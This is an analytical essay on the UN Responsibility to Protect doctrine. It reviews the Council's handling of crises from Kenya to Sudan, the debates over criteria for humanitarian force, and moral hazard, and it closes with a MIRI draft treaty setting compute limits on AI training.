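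It is doubtful whether the violence in Kenya met the just cause test. The death toll was low by the standards of the other cases, although in places the expulsions looked like ethnic cleansing and many people feared far worse. Nobody seriously proposed sending troops, so the question never had to be settled. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court later charged six prominent Kenyans with crimes against humanity but won no convictions.

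Supporters of R2P often cite Kenya as their best case. According to allAfrica's *A Growing Gap Between Principle and Implementation*, António Guterres, the current UN Secretary-General, counted mediation there and in The Gambia as successes in his 2025 report on the doctrine. Annan said he had seen the crisis through the lens of R2P. But Kenya's neighbours depended on its ports and foreign donors had invested heavily there, so they had enough reason to press for a deal without any doctrine. The case does support the Commission's insistence on trying peaceful measures early.

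### Côte d'Ivoire

Laurent Gbagbo lost the presidential run-off in Côte d'Ivoire in November 2010 and refused to leave office. His forces shot protesters and shelled a market in Abidjan, the largest city. About 3,000 people died in the conflict and as many as a million fled.

UN peacekeepers had been in Côte d'Ivoire since 2004. On 30 March 2011, four months after the presidential election, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1975, which authorised the peacekeepers to use "all necessary means" to protect civilians and to stop attacks with heavy weapons. Five days later, UN and French helicopters fired on the arsenals of the defeated president, Laurent Gbagbo. On 11 April, fighters loyal to the election's winner, Alassane Ouattara, captured Gbagbo, and the war soon ended.

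The just cause test was met in Côte d'Ivoire, though less clearly than in Darfur. The case is an odd precedent because the UN and the African Union both recognised Ouattara as president, and he wanted the help. The Council was overriding Laurent Gbagbo, who held the presidential palace, rather than the government it recognised. Russia asked whether peacekeepers should take sides, a fair question given that Ouattara's side had massacred hundreds of people in the town of Duékoué in the last days of March.

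### Libya

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi began in mid-February 2011, and his forces killed hundreds of people within days. On 26 February the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, asset freezes and travel bans and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. By 17 March Gaddafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, and he promised to show its armed rebels no mercy. That day the Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation force. The authorisation largely meets the 2001 tests. It responded to a feared massacre, aimed to protect civilians, limited the means allowed, followed sanctions (though only three weeks of them), and had the Arab League's support. It was weakest on reasonable prospects,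 since nobody had a serious plan for Libya afterwards.

The bombing lasted from 19 March to 31 October, by which time rebels had killed Gaddafi. Russia, China, South Africa and others accused NATO of using a mandate for protection to overthrow a government, which would breach right intention and proportional means. They also said it had dismissed African Union ceasefire proposals, and so had not treated force as a last resort. Brazil responded by proposing tighter control of such mandates. NATO replied that it had stayed within the resolution and that civilians were in danger as long as Gaddafi's forces could attack them. In April it had set three conditions for stopping, which Gaddafi did not meet: an end to the attacks, a withdrawal to barracks and access for aid. A UN commission of inquiry found that NATO had taken care to avoid civilian deaths, though it counted 60 in the strikes it examined.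 Benghazi escaped the assault, but estimates of the war's dead run from about 10,000 to 30,000, and a second civil war followed in 2014.

### Syria

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria began shooting at protesters in March 2011, and the conflict grew into a civil war in which the government besieged towns, bombed hospitals and used chemical weapons. The UN human rights office estimated that the fighting had killed more than 306,000 civilians by March 2021. Serious observers agree that this was large-scale loss of life and that the state caused much of it.

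Russia and China cast their first veto over Syria on 4 October 2011, against a draft resolution with nine votes in favour. Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. In May 2014 the two blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court that the other thirteen members supported. By July 2023 Russia had vetoed eighteen drafts on Syria, ten of them with China.

These drafts dealt with ceasefires, sanctions, investigations and aid, and none would have authorised an attack on the government. The last resort test depends on states being able to try such measures before they consider war, and in Syria the veto blocked many of them.

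The Council did agree in July 2014 to let UN aid convoys cross the border into Syria without the government's permission, which helped keep millions of people supplied. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *R2P References in United Nations Security Council Resolutions and Presidential Statements* (2026) lists seven resolutions on Syria. The government was bombing its people, yet in each resolution that mentions a responsibility to protect them, the Council assigned it to "the Syrian authorities".

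In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France struck chemical weapons sites in Syria without the Council's approval. Britain justified the strikes legally on humanitarian grounds, using conditions that resemble part of the Commission's list. As D'Alessandra quotes them, there must be convincing evidence of extreme distress on a large scale, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", and "no practicable alternative" to force, and the action must be proportionate and limited to relieving the suffering. These conditions cover just cause, last resort and proportional means, but not right authority. In practice, Britain decided for itself that the evidence was generally accepted. Few other states accept the British legal position.

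The strikes lasted one night. Rebels finally overthrew Assad in December 2024, more than thirteen years after the first veto.

### Myanmar's Rohingya

On 25 August 2017, after insurgents attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began burning the villages of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh within months. Doctors Without Borders estimated from surveys in the camps that at least 6,700 Rohingya had died violently in the first month. A UN fact-finding mission later called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate and called for the top generals to be investigated for genocide.

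Unlike Cyclone Nargis, the expulsions clearly fell within the four crimes, and the UN's human rights chief spoke of ethnic cleansing within three weeks. The Council did not respond until 6 November, by which time some 600,000 people had left. Britain and France had wanted a resolution but settled for a statement because China objected. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, the Council used the statement to stress "the primary responsibility of the Government of Myanmar to protect its population".

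No state proposed using force against Myanmar. China's opposition would have blocked any such proposal, and invading a country on China's border would probably have failed the reasonable prospects test as well. The Gambia took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention in 2019, but this remedy was slow and could not bring the refugees home, and about a million Rohingya remain in Bangladesh. In 2021 the same army seized power from the elected government. Myanmar's delegate told the General Assembly in July 2026 that more than 8,000 people had died since the army took power, a nationwide count that excludes the Rohingya killed earlier.

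### Gaza

Hamas and allied groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages. Israel's subsequent war in Gaza had killed more than 70,000 Palestinians by the end of 2025, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians in its count. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, its former defence minister and a Hamas commander. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. Israel rejects this and says it was defending itself against an enemy that hides among civilians.

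The number of deaths in Gaza meets the 2001 test. The Summit threshold depends on whether crimes were committed, which is disputed, though here too the evidence that at least war crimes occurred is strong. The doctrine also fits the case awkwardly because it concerns a state that fails its own population, and Gaza is not part of Israel. Many lawyers do, however, consider Israel an occupying power with duties to the people there.

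Between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six drafts that called for a ceasefire or a humanitarian pause. The last three had fourteen votes in favour. In October 2025 Israel and Hamas accepted an American plan that brought a truce. In November the Council approved the plan in resolution 2803, by thirteen votes to none with China and Russia abstaining, and authorised an international force to secure Gaza. That force may use "all necessary measures", but its tasks include disarming Hamas, and it works with Israel. The Council never considered force to protect Palestinians from the Israeli army. Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons and is an ally of the United States, so it has the kind of protection the Commission described in paragraph 4.42.

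### Sudan since 2023

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed, went to war with each other in April 2023. Nobody has a reliable death toll, but an American envoy suggested in 2024 that it might be as high as 150,000. About twelve million people have fled their homes. In 2023 RSF fighters and allied militias massacred thousands of Masalit people, a non-Arab group, in the Darfur city of El Geneina. The US government declared in January 2025 that the RSF had committed genocide.

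El Fasher was the army's last stronghold in Darfur. The RSF besieged it from the spring of 2024, and after El Geneina it was clear what would happen if the city fell. In June 2024 the Council demanded an end to the siege in resolution 2736, by fourteen votes to none with Russia abstaining. The RSF took the city on 26 October 2025. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days.

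The Commission had wanted clear evidence before any anticipatory action, and it is hard to think of a case where the evidence was clearer. In September 2024 a UN fact-finding mission called for a force to protect civilians. Guterres told the Council the following month that the conditions for a successful UN deployment did not exist. He may have been right, since such a force would have needed either the consent of two armies that did not want it or enough troops to fight both, and no government was offering those troops. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that called only for an end to the fighting and better protection of civilians, though the other fourteen members voted for it.

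Foreign governments also supplied both sides. UN experts found that reports of the United Arab Emirates arming the RSF were credible, though the Emirates denies arming it. A year and a half of warning left time to try putting pressure on suppliers, a measure well short of war.

The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's list of resolutions with R2P language includes none on the present war in Sudan. The most recent one about Sudan dates from July 2018.

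### Force in the name of foreign populations, 2025 and 2026

Israel made the plainest claim of this kind. In July 2025, fighting broke out in Suweida, in southern Syria, between Bedouin tribes and the Druze, a religious minority that also lives in Israel. Syria's new government sent in troops, some of whom reportedly abused Druze civilians. Israel bombed Syrian forces between 12 and 16 July. Its delegate told the Council that Israel had "an unwavering moral obligation to safeguard the Druze population", according to the United Nations' *Peaceful, Inclusive Political Transition in Syria at Risk*.

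Monitors had by then counted more than 370 dead, as Security Council Report (2025) noted, and Syria's own troops were among the accused, so Israel's concern had a factual basis. But the claim is weak on the other criteria. Israel's delegate also spoke of keeping south-west Syria demilitarised, which is an Israeli security aim. Israeli aircraft hit official buildings in central Damascus, far from Suweida. Israel also lacked the Security Council's authorisation.

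No member of the Council endorsed the argument. South Korea rejected it directly, saying that protecting a specific sect "is not a justifiable cause" for breaking the rule against aggression. China and Russia condemned the strikes, France appealed to Israel to stop using force against its neighbour, and the United States said it had not supported them. Israel struck southern Syria again in March 2026, also citing the Druze, and The Algemeiner's *Israel Says It Hit Syrian Government Targets After Attacks on Druze Civilians* (2026) reports that Syria again appealed to the Council.

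The American case for war on Iran was more mixed. Iran's government crushed mass protests in January 2026, killing at least 7,000 people and perhaps as many as 30,000, and President Donald Trump promised to help the protesters. Just Security's *What the Current Crises Facing Iran Mean for Human Rights* (2026) says the repression "almost certainly" amounted to crimes against humanity. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), which defends the strikes' legality, quotes an Economist editor who counted five American reasons for the war. The regime's violence against its own people was one, alongside its nuclear and missile programmes, regime change and past grievances.

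When the Council met that day, the American delegate spoke of ensuring that Iran could never threaten the world with a nuclear weapon, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*. Perhaps for this reason, other governments had little need to address the humanitarian argument. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that most members avoided explicitly condemning either attacker. Soon afterwards the Council condemned Iran for retaliating against Gulf states. The members' silence on the US-Israeli attack does not mean they accepted it, since they had other reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

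Lawyers were more outspoken. *Trump's War Against Iran Violates International Law* (Dorf on Law, 2026) denies that any customary rule permits humanitarian intervention, and D'Alessandra agrees that the claim that such a rule exists remains an outlier. She adds that the killing had peaked a month before the strikes, and that American concern for the protesters had soon given way to demands about nuclear weapons. Moving forces takes time, as she grants, so the delay alone proves little.

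In the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *When Is an Illegal War Morally Defensible?* (2026), Gareth Evans assessed the war on moral grounds. He considered the January massacre as intense as the atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans, so he did not dispute that there was just cause. But he thought only "the most gullible of observers" could believe in a humanitarian motive, and he saw no plan likely to leave Iranians better off. He also contrasted the war with Kosovo, where governments had at least claimed an exception to the law instead of treating it as irrelevant. Evans wrote in the war's first week, when its motive was easier to judge than its consequences.

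In Nigeria, a similar claim ended with the government consenting to a US strike. Tamsut (2025) recalls in *US strikes 'terrorist targets' in Nigeria* that Trump had threatened military action to protect Christians there from what he called a "genocide". When American forces struck Islamic State militants on 25 December 2025, Washington said that Nigeria's government had asked them to. Reuters' *Nigeria averts unilateral US action by cooperating on airstrike* (2025) suggests that the government may have spared itself a humiliating attack by cooperating. Consent makes such a strike much easier to defend in law, even if the threat contributed to that consent.

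### The doctrine at the UN in 2026

By 29 May 2026 the Council had used R2P language in 100 resolutions and 17 presidential statements, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. Only four of the resolutions predate 2011. In 2016 the Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect observed that diplomats could by then agree on such wording in two or three weeks.

The wording became easier to accept partly because it requires so little. In many of the resolutions counted, the Council merely recalled that a government has the primary responsibility to protect its people. Only seven expressly reaffirm or recall paragraphs 138 and 139, most recently in May 2015, and of these only the Darfur resolution concerns a single country. All eighteen resolutions counted since May 2021 concern South Sudan, the Central African Republic or the Democratic Republic of the Congo,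 where the UN has peacekeepers and the Council largely repeats the same sentence each year. Even in resolution 1973, the Council referred to the Libyan authorities' responsibility, not its own.

The Secretary-General's eighteenth report on R2P, published in June 2026, is mainly about prevention, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the UN Secretary-General's 2026 Report on R2P* (2026). Guterres compared early warning of atrocities to public health monitoring and wanted it to become a routine part of government. On coercion, he restated the Summit commitment, urged restraint in the use of the veto and pointed to the General Assembly as an alternative when the Council is deadlocked. His recommendations include national officials responsible for atrocity prevention and closer engagement with the Genocide Convention. The summary does not list criteria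 for the use of force among the priorities.

The General Assembly debated the report on 6 July. Fifty states and two regional organisations spoke, on behalf of 89 countries, and the overwhelming majority reaffirmed the Summit text, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). Twenty speakers, representing 68 states, cited Gaza when complaining of double standards. Most of those who discussed the Security Council criticised its paralysis, and Mexico said that 118 states now supported its initiative with France on the veto. Very few speakers named any country where atrocities were happening. The Centre attributes the narrow range of topics to short speaking times, but these hardly explain why so few speakers named a country, which takes only a second or two.

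Cuba objected to the doctrine itself. The United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* (2026) reports Cuba's complaint that there are no clear criteria for who decides when R2P applies, which leaves room for arbitrary use. The complaint has some merit, but Cuba belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which resisted further talks on criteria in 2005. Half a year after the American strike on its territory, Nigeria asked for partnership rather than unilateral action.

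| Case | Threshold met? | Force authorised? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darfur, from 2003 | Arguably, though the worst killing came before the Summit text | Yes, in August 2006, but Sudan refused consent; a joint force went in with consent at the end of 2007 | As many as 300,000 dead by 2008 |
| Kenya, 2007–08 | Doubtful | No; nobody sought it | More than 1,100 dead; mediation ended the crisis in two months |
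| Côte d'Ivoire, 2010–11 | Yes | Yes, after four months; peacekeepers used it within days | About 3,000 dead; Gbagbo fell and the war ended |
| Libya, 2011 | Yes, mainly on apprehended deaths | Yes, after about a month; a NATO-led coalition used it | Benghazi escaped assault; 10,000 to 30,000 dead, then a second civil war |
| Syria, from 2011 | Yes | No; Russia vetoed eighteen drafts on lesser measures | More than 306,000 civilians dead by 2021 |
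| Rohingya, 2017 | Yes | No; a statement after ten weeks | Perhaps 10,000 or more dead; over 700,000 fled |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Yes on scale; Israel disputes the crimes | Not against Israel; a force to secure a truce after two years | More than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025 |
| Sudan, from 2023 | Yes | No | Perhaps 150,000 dead by 2024; mass killing in El Fasher in 2025 |

The gravity of the harm does not predict what the Council did. Foreign militaries used force against the people in power with the Council's authorisation in two crises, Côte d'Ivoire and Libya, and both were among the smaller ones when the Council voted. The votes came within a fortnight of each other in March 2011, when Gbagbo and Gaddafi had lost the support of their regional organisations and no permanent member would veto action against them. Where a permanent member did protect the accused, as in Syria, Myanmar and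 Gaza, the Council often failed to adopt even measures far short of force. Some of the refusals to use force may have been right, because an invasion of Darfur or Myanmar could have killed more people than it saved. But the Council did not decide this by applying a test of reasonable prospects, since it had never adopted one.

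## Whether agreeing on tests in advance changes decisions

Supporters of pre-agreed criteria believe the Security Council would have handled some of these crises better if its members had first accepted tests like the Commission's. The Council has never adopted any, so nobody can compare its decisions with and without them. The available evidence is indirect and comes from how governments have argued over particular crises, and from what rebels and their opponents did when they expected foreign intervention.

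### What the criteria are supposed to do

If governments agree before a crisis that large-scale killing can justify force when the other tests are met, a government that opposes intervention can no longer dismiss a reported massacre as another country's internal affair. It has to argue that the reports are wrong or that an intervention would fail, which is embarrassing if the facts are clear. A government that wants a pretext for war must make a weak case appear to meet all six tests. The agreement also tells a government that is considering a massacre roughly what might bring in foreign troops.

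Evans hoped in 2004 that the report of the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty would make debate "more systematic, balanced and less ideological". He thought well-argued ideas influence governments even when officials claim to decide each case on its merits. He knew how hard it would be to get the Council or the General Assembly to adopt guidelines with any "precision, clarity or teeth".

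Ramesh Thakur, another commissioner, emphasized restraint more. He argued that criteria would make it harder for coalitions to justify geopolitical wars in humanitarian language, and would make the Council's deliberations more transparent.

### Bellamy's objections

Bellamy (2008) gives the fullest reply to these arguments in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Problem of Military Intervention*. He supports R2P but thinks its advocates should stop campaigning for criteria, because governments are unlikely to accept them and would not make better decisions with them.

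His main objection is that governments can agree on a threshold and still disagree about whether a case crosses it, or what to do if it does. NATO and Russia did this over Kosovo. Over Darfur, most governments accepted that the situation was grave but differed over Sudan's responsibility and the right response. Even advocates of R2P were divided. The International Crisis Group, which Evans led, argued that the tests did not justify armed intervention in Darfur, while Samantha Power and Eric Reeves, two American writers on the crisis, disagreed. The Council, however, reached agreement on Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo without any criteria.

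The split among R2P's own supporters is the most damaging of these examples. They accepted much the same principles and had much the same reports, but they disagreed about what an invasion would do. Governments can adopt criteria that require such a forecast and still disagree on the forecast itself.

Bellamy also doubts that criteria would shame states into forgoing a veto. China threatened to veto targeted sanctions and a no-fly zone for Darfur, measures far short of invasion. Much of the Non-Aligned Movement, the Arab League and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference supported its position, so it is unclear who would have pressed China to abstain.

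Bellamy argued that the Summit text leaves decisions on force to the Council, whose voting rules are already a sufficient safeguard against abuse. The closest case to an abusive authorisation he could find was Operation Turquoise, a French mission near the end of the Rwandan genocide. France's main aim was not humanitarian, but he thought the real problem was that the mission protected too few people.

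This part of his case has looked weaker since governments quarrelled over how NATO used the Council's authorisation in Libya. Voting rules give the Council much more control over whether an operation begins than over what happens next.

Criteria can also give reluctant governments an excuse not to act. In *Whither the Responsibility to Protect?*, Bellamy worried that the 2005 agreement might "inhibit attempts to build a consensus around intervention" in later cases. The argument over Cyclone Nargis supported his concern, since the list of four crimes gave states a reason to refuse. They were probably right to refuse, but the list would have given them the same excuse if they had been wrong.

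Bellamy's examples show that criteria would not settle hard cases, but criteria could still influence undecided governments. A resolution needs nine votes, so even a few such governments can matter. E-International Relations' *The Case for Criteria* contrasts his scepticism with the view of Evans and others that guidelines would improve decisions and ultimately lead to more interventions when they are needed. The claim about more interventions needs more support than it has received, since each criterion is a condition that a proposal can fail.

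### Hehir's critique and the replies

In *The Permanence of Inconsistency*, Aidan Hehir (2013) doubts that even the principle has changed the Council's decisions much. He describes the Council's record on crises inside states as mostly inertia, with "aberrant flashes of resolve" when members' interests happen to coincide with humanitarian need. He gives the veto as the main reason, and the intervention in Libya left the veto in place.

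Hehir argues that the promise itself could not do much, because if states did what they promised, nobody would have needed R2P. The Genocide Convention, for example, had been binding for decades when the Security Council failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. In *Sovereignty as Liability*, a chapter of his book on R2P, he adds that weak norms have limited influence on governments that regard breaking them as necessary for their survival. If so, criteria would have the least effect when governments care most about the outcome.

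Defenders of R2P reply that this sets the standard too high. E-International Relations' *After Syria, Whither R2P?* calls the expectation of consistency "a fool's errand" and says occasional action is better than none. Citing state practice, Bellamy wrote in *The Responsibility to Protect Turns Ten* that states had come to use the norm "almost habitually". This is consistent with his 2008 article, because he was defending the principle without the tests.

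Occasional action is evidence that R2P changes decisions only if some of it would not have happened without R2P. The Security Council and regional organisations were sending troops to protect civilians long before 2005. Kuperman, in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, lists twenty states where this had happened since 1990. His main source for the list dates from 2004, so nearly all of these deployments came before the 2005 World Summit text on R2P.

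A proper statistical test would compare similar crises before and after 2005, controlling for the scale of the killing, the interests of the Security Council's five permanent members and the availability of troops. That would be difficult because there have been so few large crises.

Hehir's account fits the crises from Darfur to Sudan better than an account in which the gravity of the harm drives decisions. Its weakness is that people can easily find an interest to explain a vote afterwards, so anyone using it needs to specify beforehand which interests will prevail.

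### The price of requiring every test

Requiring an intervention to meet all six criteria protects against pretexts, but it also blocks some rescues that ought to go ahead. The arithmetic below, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how many that could be.

Suppose a case that deserves intervention has an 80% chance of passing each of the six tests. It could fail a test because evidence is missing, because governments misjudge it or because some of them are hostile. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so almost three-quarters of deserving cases would fail. To approve 80% of deserving cases overall, each test would have to pass about 96% of them.

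In practice the tests are not independent, because the same governments judge all six, and one that dislikes a proposed war will tend to find several tests unmet. At the extreme, where any case that passes one test passes them all, the overall probability stays at 0.8. As a less extreme example, suppose half the deserving cases are clear and pass each test with probability 0.95, while the other half are unclear and pass each with probability 0.65. The average for each test is still 0.8, but about 41% of deserving cases now pass all six.

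The tests can also be negatively correlated, so that passing one makes another harder to pass, and the overall pass rate can then fall below 26%. If states wait until force is beyond doubt the last resort, they may arrive too late to have reasonable prospects of saving anyone. Limiting force to proportional means can also reduce the prospects of success.

One remedy is to accept a proposal if it passes most of the tests, which is close to how Tesón judged the Iraq war. But this also makes it easier for undeserving proposals to pass. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals for intervention are deserving, and that the other 80 pass each test with probability 0.4. The tests are again independent.

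| Rule | Deserving cases approved, of 20 | Undeserving cases approved, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all six tests | About 5 | Fewer than 1 |
| Pass at least five | About 13 | About 3 |
| Pass at least four | About 18 | About 14 |

Reducing the number of tests from six to five adds about eight rescues and three wrongful wars. Reducing it again to four adds only five more rescues and eleven more wrongful wars. On these figures, the first reduction is worthwhile unless a wrongful war is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a missed rescue. Many people would say it is, because a wrongful war kills people who would otherwise have lived and makes other governments less willing to believe the next claim.

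Pretexts are also more likely to pass when results on the tests are correlated. Suppose one in ten of the undeserving proposals is a carefully prepared pretext that passes each test with probability 0.9, and the others pass less often, so that the average pass rate on each test stays at 0.4. Then about four undeserving proposals pass all six tests, compared with fewer than one if the results were independent. This is realistic, since a government that controls the intelligence can shape the evidence on several tests at once.

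The average also obscures the effect of the right authority test. If a permanent member of the Security Council protects the accused, the Council will almost certainly not approve action, and relaxing the other five tests does not change that.

### Moral hazard

The prospect of intervention can affect the number of crises, which the calculation so far has treated as fixed. Economists use the term moral hazard for cases where protection against a risk leads people to take more of it, as when a driver with theft insurance parks somewhere less safe. Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, applied the idea to R2P in 2008. He argues that most genocidal violence is a state's retaliation against a group whose members have rebelled. If rebels expect foreign help, they may start a war they could not win alone. Some may provoke attacks on their own people to attract that help.

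For evidence, he interviewed at least a dozen leaders on the rebel side in each of two Balkan wars and checked what they said against press reports and their political opponents' accounts.

Bosnia's Muslim leaders declared independence from Yugoslavia in March 1992, although they knew their forces were weak and the Serbs had threatened war. They had twice accepted a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons and twice backed out. Every Muslim official Kuperman interviewed said they had believed international recognition would bring protection. Haris Silajdžić, later foreign minister, called the negotiations "just a farce to buy legitimacy". The leaders expected several thousand deaths. About 100,000 people died, and the 1995 settlement divided the country much like the plan they had rejected.

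In Kosovo, ethnic Albanians resisted Serbian rule peacefully for eight years, until the Kosovo Liberation Army began a campaign of shooting Serbian police in late 1997. Hashim Thaçi, one of its founders, admitted that the rebels knew they were endangering "a great number of lives". Dugi Gorani, an Albanian negotiator, recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that Kosovo would get no permanent foreign diplomatic presence unless it passed "the quota of five thousand deaths".

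These interviews are strong evidence of what the leaders expected, although participants in a war that ended well for them may exaggerate how much they planned. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Most of the Bosnian officials said they would still have seceded, but with more weapons and international support. Kuperman also presents the two wars as illustrations of his theory, and two cases can't show how common the problem is.

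More importantly, nobody had published criteria for intervention at the time. The Bosnians' hopes of intervention came from recognition by Western governments and the recent rescues of Kuwait and the Iraqi Kurds, while the Kosovo Albanians' hopes came partly from American threats against Serbia. With clear criteria, the Bosnians might have known that recognition did not guarantee intervention, but the KLA might equally have known exactly what to provoke.

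Bellamy thinks R2P would reduce moral hazard if it were properly understood. The legal definition of a crime against humanity leaves a government considerable room to fight rebels before it crosses the threshold, and rebels who understand this have less reason to expect rescue. He adds that Kuperman's remedies, such as rewarding peaceful movements and refusing to intervene unless a state's response is grossly disproportionate, are largely what R2P already recommends. This deals with reckless rebels better than with cynical ones, who would need a worse massacre to trigger an intervention if the threshold were higher.

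Another difficulty is that the threat of intervention ought to deter governments, which can see it as well as the rebels can. Kuperman acknowledges this puzzle and offers several explanations. For instance, each side may believe what it wants to believe, or a government may accept the risk of intervention to discourage other groups from rebelling.

Using a formal model, Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, find that stronger commitments to stop atrocities can reduce them overall if the intervening party is relatively neutral and also penalizes the leaders responsible in other ways. NATO's interventions in Kosovo and Libya did not meet the condition of neutrality, because its bombing helped the rebels in both. Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, models two ways of intervening in a war like Syria's. One strengthens the weaker side until neither can win, and the other penalizes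 the killing of civilians. In the model, the first leads the government to commit more atrocities.

*Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) points out that a failure to intervene can also cause wars, by leaving aggressors undeterred. In its model, the best policy may be to intervene at random, because predictable rules can encourage whichever side would gain from them to attack. No government could defend such a policy to the victims it left out, although the Council's actual record may also look random to a rebel commander. The results of these models depend on their assumptions, but they suggest that it matters a great deal whether an intervention protects civilians or strengthens an army.

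Kuperman later proposed, in *Why R2P Backfires and How to Fix It*, that outsiders should not intervene in ways that help rebels unless the state has targeted civilians. This rule would remove some of the temptation to rebel, but rebels would still be tempted to provoke a massacre, because a massacre would meet the condition. The rule could also reward false reports of massacres. A policy brief on Libya from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns of rebel propaganda "falsely crying genocide" and estimates that NATO's intervention multiplied the war's death toll at least sevenfold. That estimate depends heavily on what Gaddafi's forces would have done in Benghazi without the intervention, which nobody can observe.

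### Staying just below the threshold

A government that knows the threshold can commit abuses that fall short of it. Kuperman believes Serbia did this in 1998. Its forces attacked villages they suspected of sheltering rebels but avoided mass expulsions, apparently for fear of NATO. About 700 people had died by October, and he estimates the rate of killing at roughly a hundredth of the rate in Bosnia in 1992.

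This is partly a success for deterrence, since people who would have died under an unrestrained campaign survived. But the restraint lasts only while the government finds it worthwhile. Serbia agreed to a ceasefire in October 1998 under threat of bombing, then resumed its campaign after the KLA used the pause to retake territory. NATO's later terms went further and threatened Serbia's control of Kosovo, and Belgrade rejected them despite the threat. When NATO began bombing in March 1999, Serbian forces expelled about 850,000 people.

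Governments can also react to a threshold by blaming the killing on militias, or by trying to finish it before anyone can respond. And they could continue the abuses that the Commission excluded, such as systematic discrimination, for decades. The Commission left "large scale" undefined, which makes it harder for governments to calculate how much violence they can commit without triggering intervention, but also gives them a weaker warning.

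### Brazil and China propose monitoring

After Libya, some governments wanted a way to control an intervention once it had begun. Evans called the quarrel over Libya and the Council's later paralysis on Syria something of a "mid-life crisis" for R2P, but he expected R2P to survive it.

In November 2011 Brazil, then an elected member of the Council, circulated a note on "responsibility while protecting". Brazil brought back much of what the Summit had dropped, proposing that states exhaust peaceful means, use proportionate force and avoid doing more harm than they prevent. Its new proposal was that these conditions apply throughout an operation. Brazil also wanted the Council to limit authorisations in time and scope and to monitor how states interpreted and carried them out.

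In 2012 Ruan Zongze, of a research institute attached to China's foreign ministry, proposed a Chinese version called "responsible protection". Intervening states would protect civilians rather than a political party or an armed group, would not overthrow the government, and would be responsible for rebuilding the country. The UN would supervise the operation, evaluate the results and hold the intervening states to account.

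Monitoring addresses a weakness in the original tests, which is that governments have to apply them to a plan. It would let the Council use evidence that appears only once an operation is under way, such as how far Russian forces advanced in Georgia.

Neither proposal became a Council rule. American and European governments suspected that Brazil's note would obstruct future operations, and objected that it seemed to require states to try every peaceful measure in sequence, however urgent the crisis. Brazil softened that point in 2012, but its term on the Council had ended and it never turned the note into a draft resolution. Its interest faded after Antonio Patriota, the foreign minister who had promoted the idea, left office in 2013. China's government never formally submitted Ruan's version to the UN.

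Better drafting also could not have removed the conflict of interest among the permanent members. Resolution 1973 had no expiry date, so ending the Libyan operation early required a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. If a resolution has an expiry date, any permanent member can end the operation by vetoing its renewal. That would restrain the intervening states, but it could also leave the people they were protecting exposed in the middle of a war. In 2011 an expiry date would have let Russia or China end the bombing, and the three NATO members with vetoes had little reason to give them that power.

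## A draft treaty that would authorise force against superintelligence projects

The Security Council never adopted the Commission's tests, but four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have drafted something similar for AI. They think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles under which states would stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades. Article XII would let a state attack AI projects in other countries, on conditions that governments accept in advance. The researchers offer the text as an example and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

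An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Executive Council has fifteen seats, five of them for the Security Council's permanent members, and decides most matters by majority. In November 2025 the drafters replaced this with an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps that arrangement and the same limits on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper under the same title in conference proceedings that July.

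### What the draft prohibits

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities, but settled for training compute because inspectors can measure it:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is illegal.
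- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10²² FLOP, developers must submit their code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ceiling is low, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones on that scale, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. States would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

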